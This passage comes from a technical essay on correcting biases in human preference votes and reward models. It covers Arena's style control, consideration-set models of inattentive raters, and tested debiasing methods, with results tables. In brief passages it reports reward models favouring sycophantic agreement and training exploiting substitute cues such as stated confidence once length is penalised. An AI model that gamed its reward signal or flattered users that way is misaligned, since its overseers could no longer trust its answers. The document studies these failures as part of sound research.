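LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the idea to the human votes on Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS then ran. The usual ranking comes from a logistic regression with one constant per model. Style control adds four features:

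log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ₁ · length + γ₂ · lists + γ₃ · headers + γ₄ · bold

Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then normalised. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 counts as a 2% difference, while 40 tokens against 20 counts as 33%.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these are effects per standard deviation, a length advantage of one standard deviation gives an otherwise equal answer about a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length, or for something else correlated with length.

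GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th in the ranking and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In April 2025, Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, added controls for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Style control remains part of the ranking system. LMArena (now Arena), the company that took over the leaderboard, published the code that produces its rankings, including the style extension. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company switched the search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there.

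In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes cast mid-conversation. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that models have when a model from the same company wrote the earlier turns. The second term is close to a constant for familiarity, and Arena describes the advantage as a bias. But an answer that fits the style and content of the conversation might also be more useful, and the regression would remove that benefit too.

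Arena could add an answer's mean log-likelihood under an open base model as another feature. The model constants would absorb each model's average quality, so the new coefficient would come mostly from prompts where a model's answer is more or less predictable than usual for that model. This would be better than comparing strong models with weak ones. But the coefficient still would not purely measure bias, because a model may also write more predictable text on the questions it understands best.

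### Controlling for part of the quality

Regressions like these can remove quality along with bias. LMSYS give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Suppose showing the steps adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning and makes an answer one standard deviation longer. If length varies for no other reason, the regression assigns the whole 0.5 to length. A model that shows its steps more often then gets no credit for it in the corrected ranking.

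Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, meaning it lies on the path from the model to the judge's verdict. Holding length fixed shows which model would win if the answers were equally long, even if one is longer because it covers something the other missed. This is a narrower question than which model is better, but it is the right one for a mediator like empty padding.

Correcting for tone has the same problem. In Arena's votes, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this reflects prompts like "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. A correction that applies the same coefficient to every prompt treats an unwelcome insult the same as one the user asked for.

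Correcting for likelihood is most dangerous when likelihood is low. A weak model that writes garbled sentences will lose many comparisons, and its text will also be improbable. The regression could attribute the losses to low likelihood and raise the model's corrected score. Even among good answers, the correction would remove the credit for useful standard terms such as "atmospheric pressure".

### What could identify the shared bias?

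Since votes cannot separate familiarity from quality by themselves, the missing information has to come from somewhere else.

Researchers can measure quality without relying on anyone's taste by testing programs or checking mathematics answers against a known solution. If raters still prefer the likelier of two correct answers, accuracy cannot be the reason. Researchers can also plant flaws themselves. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji built a set of deliberately flawed answers, some with factual errors, so they knew which answers were worse without asking a rater. Both approaches miss flaws that nobody tests for or plants, such as a correct program being hard to read.

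Pairs of rewrites that differ only in wording remove most of those other differences, but researchers can still estimate only the sum a + θ. If such pairs produced a 60% preference, researchers would know that the wording caused it, but not whether the wording helped readers. To find out, they could give each version to different readers and test what they learned. If both groups learned equally well and read equally fast, little of the 0.41 could be a benefit to readers.

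Annotators with a known bias can also fix the level. Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased, but leave this to future work. Suppose such people chose the familiar wording in 52% of the rewritten pairs. Because their θ is zero, the real value of familiar wording would be ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. If ordinary raters chose it 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41, their bias would be 0.41 − 0.08, or 0.33, about four fifths of their preference. The difficulty is identifying unbiased people. Selecting raters because they choose familiar wording half the time would assume that its value is zero, so researchers would need other evidence that the raters judge well, such as how often they spot planted errors.

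## Can consideration sets separate what is noticed from what is preferred?

Interpreting a constant of 0.41 as a preference for familiar answers assumes that raters read both answers. But the votes could look the same if raters sometimes didn't properly read the unfamiliar one. Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options a person actually weighs, and they have developed ways to tell whether people overlook an option or dislike it.

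### Choice in two stages

A consideration-set model splits a choice into noticing and preferring:

P(j) = Σ_C P(C) · P(j|C)

Here C is a set of options, P(C) is the chance that the chooser considers exactly the options in C, and P(j|C) is the chance that they pick option j from it. The sum runs over every set that contains j. Suppose 30% of commuters don't know about a new bus route, and the other 70% split evenly between the bus and the car. The bus then gets 35% of the trips. A logit model fitted as if everyone knew about the bus would give the car a constant of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, and a planner might wrongly conclude that people dislike the bus.

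Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, credit this approach to Charles Manski's 1977 work. They apply it to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme, where more than 90% of people keep the plan they have. Moving people to a cheaper plan does them little good if they stay because switching is a nuisance, but it could help a lot if they never looked at the other plans. The estimates suggest that both happen. Moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones.

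In AI preference data, an answer can fail to be considered at two points. The first is when the model writes responses. If it uses the "less air leans on the pot" wording once in a hundred answers, and the developer samples two answers per prompt, that wording appears in only about 2% of comparisons. The second is when a rater reads one answer carefully and skims the other.

When a rater compares two answers, only skimming is a consideration failure in the economists' sense, and it can make an answer lose a vote it would have won if read carefully. An answer the model never wrote is not one of the rater's options, so it gets no votes either way.

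### Disliked or ignored?

Suppose raters ignore the unfamiliar answer in 20% of comparisons and pick the familiar one by default. In the other 80%, they read both and judge only by quality, following the Bradley–Terry formula. When the answers are equally good, the familiar one wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60% of the time. A constant of 0.41 gives the same result. The two explanations come apart when the unfamiliar answer is much better:

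| Quality advantage of the unfamiliar answer (log-odds) | Familiar answer wins, constant of 0.41 | Familiar answer wins, unfamiliar one ignored 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 (it is much worse) | 97% | 96% |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 36% | 42% |
| 2 | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | 7% | 24% |
| 5 | 1% | 21% |

A large enough quality advantage can overcome a rater's lean toward the familiar answer, but only if the rater reads the better one. With inattentive raters, the familiar answer's win rate therefore levels off at 20% as the advantage grows, instead of falling to zero. At an advantage of 3, the familiar answer would win 7% of the time under a lean and 24% under inattention, and about 100 pairs would be enough to tell the two apart. At an advantage of 1, it would take closer to 1,000.

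The difference matters for correcting a reward model. A reward model that matched the inattentive votes in the row for an advantage of 3 would put the unfamiliar answer ahead by only ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.16. Adding back the constant of 0.41 raises this to 1.57, still about half the true advantage. The correction would therefore work when the two answers are nearly equal, but would fall short when the unfamiliar answer is much better.

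As of December 2026, nobody appears to have fitted a consideration-set model to votes on AI responses, so this test is a proposal. To run it, researchers could plant increasingly serious errors in the familiar answers. They would only need to know whether the familiar answer's win rate keeps falling or levels off, not the size of each gap in log-odds.

Careless voting would also make the familiar answer's win rate level off. If 40% of votes were coin flips, the familiar answer would win at least 20% of the time however bad it was and lose at least 20% of the time however good it was. Raters who ignore only the unfamiliar answer, however, would almost always pick a much better familiar one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers therefore need pairs where the familiar answer is much better as well as pairs where it is much worse.

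A harder case is a rater who reads both answers and, 20% of the time, picks the familiar one regardless of quality. The votes would be identical to those of a rater who ignores the other answer. To separate the two, researchers could show the answers one at a time and ask a question about each before the vote. If the familiar answer's share of equal-quality pairs fell from 60% to 50%, the raters had probably been ignoring the other one. If it stayed at 60%, they prefer familiar text even after reading both. (Forced reading could also change the preference itself, because odd wording may become easier to follow with more effort.)

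Reading times are cheaper to collect but harder to interpret, since a rater can leave a page open without reading it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend treating such data, including eye-tracking, as a correlate of consideration rather than a direct measure of it.

### Finding inattention without watching the reader

In many consideration-set models, each option's chance of being noticed depends on its own attributes. Joffre Swait and Moshe Ben-Akiva used such a model in 1987. Researchers usually fit these models using excluded variables, some of which affect only what people notice and others only what they like.

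Good excluded variables are hard to find. Advertising may tell people that a product exists, but it may also make them want it. Some studies assume that prices do not affect attention, which rules out shoppers who search harder when they expect to save money.

For AI responses, display order is a better candidate, because developers can randomise it without changing either answer. Ghafouri and colleagues already recommend random order as a check for satisficing, which is settling for an answer that seems good enough. Suppose raters ignore the unfamiliar answer 10% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The familiar answer then wins 55% and 65% of pairs of equal quality, respectively. Order might also sway raters who read both answers, so researchers should also check pairs in which the unfamiliar answer is much better. If attention is the cause, the familiar answer's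 win rate in those pairs should level off at 10% when it comes second and 30% when it comes first.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl showed that researchers can sometimes do without excluded variables. In standard choice models with full attention, raising the price of people's current plan by $100 drives away as many of them as cutting the price of every other plan by $100. But people who aren't looking at the other plans won't notice those price cuts, while a higher bill for their own plan might make them start looking.

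The same reasoning works for answers if a planted error lowers quality by the same amount wherever it appears. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters ignore the unfamiliar one 20% of the time. If researchers improve the unfamiliar answer by 1 log-odds, it wins 0.8 × 0.731, or 58.5% of votes. Planting an error that makes the familiar answer worse by 1 log-odds creates the same quality gap, but the error may also prompt some raters to look at the other answer. If raters then ignore the unfamiliar answer only 10% of the time, it wins 0.9 × 0.731, or 65.8%. A model that assumes raters always consider both answers predicts the same share in both cases.

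The ratio of the two shares, 65.8 to 58.5, equals 0.9/0.8, so it reveals how much attention rose in proportion. For small changes, the general version is

proportional change in attention = (effect of the default's attribute on the rival's share − effect of the rival's attribute on the default's share) / the rival's share

This gives only the change in attention. To find its level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that a bad enough default makes everyone look at the alternatives, and work backwards from that point. Their method also can't detect inattention if raters ignore the unfamiliar answer equally often whatever the two answers are like, because the symmetry then still holds. Only the levelling-off in the table would reveal that kind of inattention.

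The researchers tested the approach in a lab experiment where they knew which goods people could see. 149 Yale students each made 50 choices from random subsets of ten goods from the university bookstore, with expensive goods appearing more often. A logit model that assumed all ten goods were always available estimated the effect of a dollar on utility at −0.054, compared with −0.173 when the model used the actual subsets. The consideration-set model, which was not given the subsets, estimated −0.157 or −0.196, depending on the fitting method. The logit model that assumed all ten goods were available underestimated the students' aversion to high prices because expensive goods appeared more often. Similarly, a reward model could overestimate how much people like familiar text if they are just more likely to notice it.

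This is encouraging, but the researchers generated the selections using the same rule their model assumes. In real comparisons, attention to one answer may depend on the other in ways the model doesn't allow.

### Correcting for how the rivals were sampled

Daniel McFadden developed a correction in 1978 for cases where the researcher, rather than the chooser, works with a limited set of options. For example, a household picks one home out of thousands, and the researcher compares it with a few others drawn from a list. If the list contains too many city flats, flats will appear too often among the rejected homes and look less popular than they are. McFadden's correction adds a term to the utility of each option i:

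corrected utility of i = utility of i + ln P(researcher draws this set | i was the choice)

AI training has a close parallel in demonstrations, which are expert answers that the developer treats as better than answers sampled from a model. Zeng and colleagues describe several methods that use such pairs. Suppose experts use the textbook wording about boiling water half the time, and the model uses it 80% of the time. An expert's textbook answer is paired with an unusual model answer in 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of pairs. An expert's unusual answer is paired with a textbook model answer in 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The textbook wording is therefore treated as better in only a fifth of the pairs in which the wordings differ, a log-odds of −1.39, even though experts use both equally often. The correction adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which brings the log-odds back to zero.

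Without the correction, the learned reward falls by one unit for every nat added to an answer's total log-likelihood under the model that wrote the rivals. That would be a typicality weight α of −1, caused entirely by sampling. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), one of the methods Zeng and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by scoring each answer as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the model that wrote the rivals. If β is 1 and the loss is logistic, dividing by the second probability makes exactly the right correction.

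Ordinary preference data don't need this correction. The developer draws both answers before the vote, so the pair would be the same whichever one won, and the extra terms cancel. If a model uses the textbook wording 80% of the time, 32% of comparisons will have one answer with each wording, but raters who like both wordings equally will still split their votes evenly on those pairs. Applying the correction anyway would wrongly add 1.39 to the log-odds in favor of the textbook wording.

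Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note that alternative-specific constants can sometimes correct for sampled options, but not for limited attention. When the options' attributes affect which ones raters notice, changing one answer can affect how raters respond to another, and a fixed constant cannot capture that effect.

Sampling can still distort ordinary preference data if the reward model has the wrong form. Suppose each extra nat per token raises the reward by 0.5 for ordinary text and lowers it by 0.5 for repetitive text. With the same raters, a reward model that allows only one slope, α, would estimate it near 0.4 if 90% of the comparisons were between ordinary answers, and near zero if half were. This assumes that the likelihood gaps are equally spread out in both groups.

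A flexible reward model avoids this only where it has data. Zeng and colleagues give a small example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first answer half the time, the second half the time, and the third never. Raters prefer the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second answer has zero probability, even if the third answer, which nobody has rated, gets most of the probability. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty rules this out, because the penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

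### Rational inattention

A rater might also skim because careful reading isn't worth the effort. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay modelled this in 2015. Their chooser doesn't know how good the options are, can learn as much as they like, and pays a cost λ for each nat of information. The best strategy gives

P(i) = pᵢ · exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ · exp(vⱼ/λ)

where vᵢ is the value of option i and pᵢ is how often the chooser picks it on average across all cases. This is the formula for the optimum of KL-penalised training, with p in place of π_ref and λ in place of β. Zeng and colleagues point out that the penalty in such a formula can represent a limited capacity to process information.

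The average choice rates work like alternative-specific constants. If a rater picks the familiar answer 60% of the time overall, that answer has a log-odds advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in every comparison. If the options look alike beforehand, their average choice rates are equal and the model reduces to ordinary logit.

A rationally inattentive rater therefore matches the column for the constant in the earlier table, with quality measured in units of λ. If the familiar answer won 7% of the time against a much better rival, that would rule out raters who ignore one answer a fifth of the time, but not rationally inattentive raters. Their lean toward familiar answers may be sensible if those answers have usually been better in the past. Paying raters more for accuracy is one way to test for this lean. It gives them more reason to read carefully, so the constant should matter less compared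 with quality.

The analogy to training has limits. A rater's p depends on experience, so it should fall for familiar answers if unfamiliar ones start to win more often on merit, whereas the reference model normally stays fixed during training. A rater can also set p to zero for options that aren't worth investigating, and *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* uses this model to explain why people consider only some of their options. A language model, by contrast, usually gives even strange answers some small probability. Finally, the rater is penalized for finding out how good the answers are, while training penalizes moving away from π_ref when a reward model has already scored the answers.

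Taking the likeness too literally would lead to absurd predictions about raters. Zeng and colleagues use the formula for the optimum to derive a likelihood for pairwise votes in which each answer's weight includes its probability under π_ref. This likelihood matches the Bradley–Terry model only if π_ref gives all answers equal probability. If raters really chose this way, they would favour the more probable of two equally good answers by about 22,000 to 1 when the answers' total log-likelihoods under π_ref differed by 10 nats.

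### What larger menus add

Researchers can also learn about attention by adding and removing options. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) makes the mild assumption that removing an option someone hadn't noticed doesn't change what they notice. Suppose a rater picks the textbook answer from a menu of three, then switches when the researcher removes one of the other two. She must have noticed the removed answer and preferred the textbook answer to it.

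Pairwise comparisons alone can't produce such a switch, because removing one answer leaves nothing to choose between. Without some assumption about attention, any set of choices fits any preferences, since the rater might have ignored everything except the answer she picked. Even with that assumption, we can't infer anything about a rater's preferences if her choices never switch in this way, according to the lecture slides *Bounded Rationality*.

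Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, infer more from choice data by assuming that people notice each option independently, with a fixed probability, and pick the best one they notice. Suppose a rater prefers the unusual explanation of boiling water but notices it only 40% of the time, against 90% for the textbook one. She picks the unusual explanation 40% of the time. She picks the textbook one more often, even though she likes it less, because 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9) it is the only one she notices. She picks neither in the remaining 6% of cases.

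We can infer her preference by removing one answer at a time. She still picks the unusual answer 40% of the time when the textbook one is removed, but when the unusual answer is removed, she picks the textbook one 90% of the time, up from 54%. An answer can take choices only from one she likes less, so she must prefer the unusual answer.

With three answers a, b and c, researchers can even measure attention without knowing the ranking. Manzini and Mariotti show that

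attention to a = 1 − √[N(a,b) · N(a,c) / N(b,c)]

where N(a,b) is how often people choose nothing when offered a and b. If the three rates are 2%, 10% and 5%, attention to a is 1 − √0.04, or 80%.

Forced comparisons have no "neither" option, so this formula cannot apply to them. Adding one would help only partly, because a rater might choose "neither" after reading both answers and finding them bad. The model also assumes that people notice an answer equally often whatever else is on the menu, which seems doubtful for a rater facing several long answers. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if attention can vary freely from menu to menu, the model can fit any data.

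Larger menus also bring back the IIA problem, because the logit formula treats a paraphrase as a new competitor to every answer. If 60% of raters prefer the textbook explanation and 40% the unusual one, the logit model correctly puts the textbook answer ahead by 0.41 when the two are compared as a pair. If raters instead see two textbook versions and one unusual answer, the votes split 30%, 30% and 40%, and the logit model puts the unusual answer ahead by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, as *RLHF and IIA* shows for a case with these numbers. A model that samples the menu will often produce several versions of a likely answer, so this mistake would make α look too low.

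The same paper showed the failure with a real reward model and a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the raters, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. When each menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated raters still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but they split those choices among three answers, so each got only about 23%, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

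Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, had more success with larger menus. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best answer, or the best two in order, from menus of five. They used the logit model and also a Mallows model, which depends only on the order of the answers, so in a pair it gives the better answer the same chance of winning however much better it is.

| Choice model | Training data | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
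| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit (ordinary DPO) | pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Mallows | pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Logit | best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Mallows | best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows | best two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 13 percentage points from the first row to the last, but the length-controlled rate rose by less than one point, so much of the improvement may come from longer answers. Most of the raw gain came from changing the choice model while still using pairs.

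These results don't show that larger menus would work as well with human raters, because a single reward model supplied all the feedback in Tang and Feng's experiments. That reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't overlook one, and it doesn't contain groups with different preferences, whose votes could split between paraphrases. The Mallows model wouldn't solve the paraphrase problem either. If it predicts a 60–40 split between the textbook and unusual answers, adding a second version of the textbook answer, ranked just below the first, cuts the unusual answer's predicted share from 40% to 21%.

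Tang and Feng also assume that the menu affects choices only through the answers' rewards. If raters overlook unfamiliar answers for reasons unrelated to quality, a reward model trained this way would learn the oversight as a preference. To separate oversight from preference, researchers could show human raters the same answers in pairs and in menus of three, let them choose "neither", and ask afterwards which answers they had read. They would also need a choice model that groups paraphrases, such as the nested logit, which lets similar options share part of their random error.

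## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

If a reward model seems to favour likely text, a developer can change its training comparisons, its training method, its internal activations or its output scores. Published corrections mostly target cues that are easier to see, such as length, overconfidence and sycophancy. They are still a good guide because likelihood, like those cues, is hard to correct for when it is partly a sign of quality.

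### Changing the comparisons

The simplest data correction balances the dataset so that longer answers are preferred no more often than shorter ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this by Yuyan Bu and colleagues. Balancing weakened the link between reward and length, but the reward model also became less accurate. Its failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

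Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data can be more precise than balancing it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added such pairs and brought reward models closer to human preferences on jargon and vagueness, though not clearly on length. Curating data against length can overcorrect, as seems to have happened with the newer reward models that prefer a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one.

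### Changing how the reward model learns

Another approach trains the reward model with two heads, one that learns to track length and one that learns to avoid it, and the developer keeps only the second. Lamparth and colleagues report that the method's inventors found it removed nearly all of the length correlation and preserved most of the accuracy. When Bu and colleagues tested it, however, it had the same drawbacks as balancing the data.

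In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that their method can work. They assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and response, and that some of these factors depend on a cue the developer can measure, while the rest are independent of it. If the text determines the factors uniquely, and the cue has a rich enough influence on the dependent factors, a model can recover all the information in the independent ones. The reward model then uses only that information.

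The method guarantees only independence from the cue, which doesn't ensure quality. If the cue were likelihood, and clear answers tended to be more likely, the method would discard clarity along with any bias.

A second theorem uses differences between raters to recover the factors they all rely on, so the developer doesn't have to name a cue. These are the right factors only if every rater uses all the genuine ones and no spurious factor influences every rater. If all raters shared a taste for typical text, that taste would therefore count as quality, as it would under bias-adjusted DPO.

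In one experiment, Ng and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly in preferred answers, then varied how well it predicted the better answer at test time. In the worst case, their reward model picked the better answer 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. In a similar test with product reviews, the figures were 60% and 31%. These gains are large, but 63% accuracy is still poor. The experiments also used BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

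### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training. For length, they start with the concise and verbose correct answers from their GSM8K test. They record the network's final internal state for every answer, average the states for the verbose answers, and subtract the average for the concise ones. Scaled to length one, this difference of means is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then delete that direction from the state h of any new answer:

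h_new = h − (p · h) p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), removing the component of h along p leaves (0, 4). With a linear head w, the reward changes by −(w · p)(p · h). Long answers therefore lose reward if the head favoured verbosity and gain reward if it penalized verbosity, so the same procedure can correct a length bias in either direction.

On the maths questions, the correction raised the rate at which the AllenAI reward model chose a verbose correct answer over an incorrect one from 56.2% to 75.5%. The model's accuracy with concise answers hardly changed. The older DeBERTa model lost its preference for long text, and its correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The same correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model because the correction removed a penalty on long answers.

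The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no worse because the drop is within a margin of five percentage points, which is generous. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points for the AllenAI model and 2.2 points for DeBERTa.

Each reward model also picked the best of 64 answers to GSM8K maths questions. Removing the direction raised the average share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points. Removing the direction seems to help most when the original bias is severe.

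The method failed on sycophancy. Deleting the direction for agreement increased how often the AllenAI model accepted a user's wrong suggestion, from 76% to 89%, on multiple-choice maths questions it had answered correctly on its own. On questions it had got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%. The network apparently represents agreement with correct and incorrect suggestions in much the same way.

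#### Is model style really resistant?

Fein and colleagues group sensitivity to particular models' styles with sycophancy, as biases that are resistant to correction. This sensitivity is the closest thing to likelihood in their study. They argue that style is entangled with content and depends nonlinearly on the prompt, so deleting one direction cannot isolate it.

They tested this by training a linear classifier to detect style from the reward models' activations, deleting the direction it used, and training another classifier. They didn't correct the rewards for style. They scored each classifier by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The first classifiers scored 0.66 to 0.85 for style, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for length, so style is harder to read from the activations.

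After the deletion, the style scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, at least as close to chance as the length scores, which fell to between 0.51 and 0.77. One direction therefore contained most of the style information that a linear classifier could find. Deleting it might still damage the reward or leave nonlinear style information behind, but only a test on actual rewards could show that.

### Freezing neurons

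In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons instead. They use 500 benchmark examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each of five cues: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. When the reward model scores a new answer, they set those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values.

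The difference between two answers is then

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two answers with their prompt, and m* is the set of fixed values. In causal analysis this is a controlled direct effect, the part of the difference that doesn't pass through the frozen neurons. It equals the difference in quality only if those neurons carry nothing but the unwanted cues, and if the cues don't reach the score by another path. Choosing neurons by correlation can't guarantee either condition. A neuron that responds to useful detail will also correlate with length, for example.

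### Adjusting the scores

A developer can also adjust the reward score without changing the network. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per character. Post-hoc calibration, which Zeyu Huang and colleagues introduced, fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many answers, then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from its score. This isolates quality if true quality is, on average, the same at every length, but if longer answers tend to be better, it also removes some of the reward due to their quality.

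Shinoda and colleagues compared these two corrections with their own on FsfairX, a reward model with a strong bias toward formatting. They used RM-Bench, which includes pairs where the better answer is more stylish and pairs where it is plainer. They also used each version of the reward model to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

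| Correction | Accuracy when the better answer is more stylish | Accuracy when it is plainer | Overall accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 37.8% | 49.7% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 47.1% |
| Frozen neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 39.5% | 51.2% |

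Calibration replaced a preference for stylish answers with a preference for plain ones and left overall accuracy unchanged. Freezing neurons avoided that trade-off mainly by changing very little. Freezing raised both win rates by less than two points, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 805 prompts. With a different reward model and Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the raw win rate from 57.2% to 56.6%.

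Calibration can also fail because it pools different prompts. Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high scores, and questions about capital cities get short answers with lower scores. Reward then rises with length across the dataset, even if length doesn't affect reward among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the overall trend penalizes longer answers to every prompt.

In Lamparth and colleagues' analysis of best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average size of the reward–length correlation across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Deleting the verbosity direction reduced this within-prompt average to 0.04. Calibration also lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy on the GSM8K questions from 71.5% to 67.9%.

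### Reward bias substitution

A correction can remove the bias it targets and still make a model worse, because training may exploit another cue instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

A simplified case from their proof shows how it happens. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, one other irrelevant cue and true quality. In the reference model's responses, each of these follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer removes length from the reward, the average of any other trait in the trained model changes by

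−(correlation of that trait with length) / β

Traits that go with short answers therefore become more common. Confidence is a likely example, since hedging takes extra words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. With β = 1, quality falls by half a standard deviation if its correlation with length is 0.5, and rises by the same amount if the correlation is −0.5.

These correlations depend on the reference model, while a reward benchmark uses a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model, with the same benchmark results, can improve one reference model and harm another. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. To find out whether a correction helps, developers have to train a model with the reward model before and after the correction, then measure quality and the other cues in the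 output each time.

The formal definition of "substitution" covers any change in another irrelevant cue, even a decrease, when quality doesn't improve. In the example used in the proof, the other cue falls.

#### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to look for substitution in practice. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions with free-form answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

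| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The untrained model also scored 56% on TriviaQA, so the damage came from the penalty, not from reinforcement learning in general. Answers became 17% shorter, and factual accuracy fell by 15 points, a drop the multiple-choice test didn't detect.

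The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but the evidence that training shifted from length to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 points of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the model refused more questions. The 95% interval for the lowest accuracy is also wide, at 29% to 52%.

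Training with a length penalty produced no significant change in how often the model gave way when a user challenged its answer. An increase in sycophancy was plausible because, in 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference bias. Twelve reported that the trained model's output improved, but didn't track enough other cues to rule out substitution. None measured confidence in that output.

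#### What happens to likelihood if only length is corrected?

The experiment did not track likelihood. Based on the formula, a length penalty would probably make text slightly less typical per token but make each response more likely as a whole, because shorter answers tend to have a lower mean log-likelihood but a higher total.

Removing length from the reward would leave the typicality weight α in place. Among answers of the same length, the trained model would still favour likely wording as much as before. This preference could grow if the developer then lowered β until the model's KL divergence from the reference model was the same as without the correction. In the simplified case with three uncorrelated traits, this would increase the shift in quality, which helps, and the shift in typicality, which hurts, by about 22% each.

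### Correcting for likelihood itself

None of the corrections above targets a base model's log-likelihood. A correction could do so by matching training pairs on likelihood or by subtracting a fitted likelihood term from the reward.

Matching would keep only pairs whose two answers have nearly the same mean log-likelihood. Raters' taste for typical text would then have little effect on which answer wins, so the reward model could not easily learn it. But the reward model could keep any preference for likely text that it inherited from its starting model, because these pairs would not train it to ignore likelihood.

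Matching would also discard most of the data. If the log-likelihood gaps between HelpSteer's paired responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.62 nats per token, only about 13% of pairs differ by less than 0.1 nats per token. That would leave around 900 of the 6,874 pairs with equal correctness. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, so discarding data could worsen the part of the problem that reward models inherit from their base models.

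Subtraction keeps all the data. The corrected reward would be

r(x,y) − α̂ · mean log-likelihood

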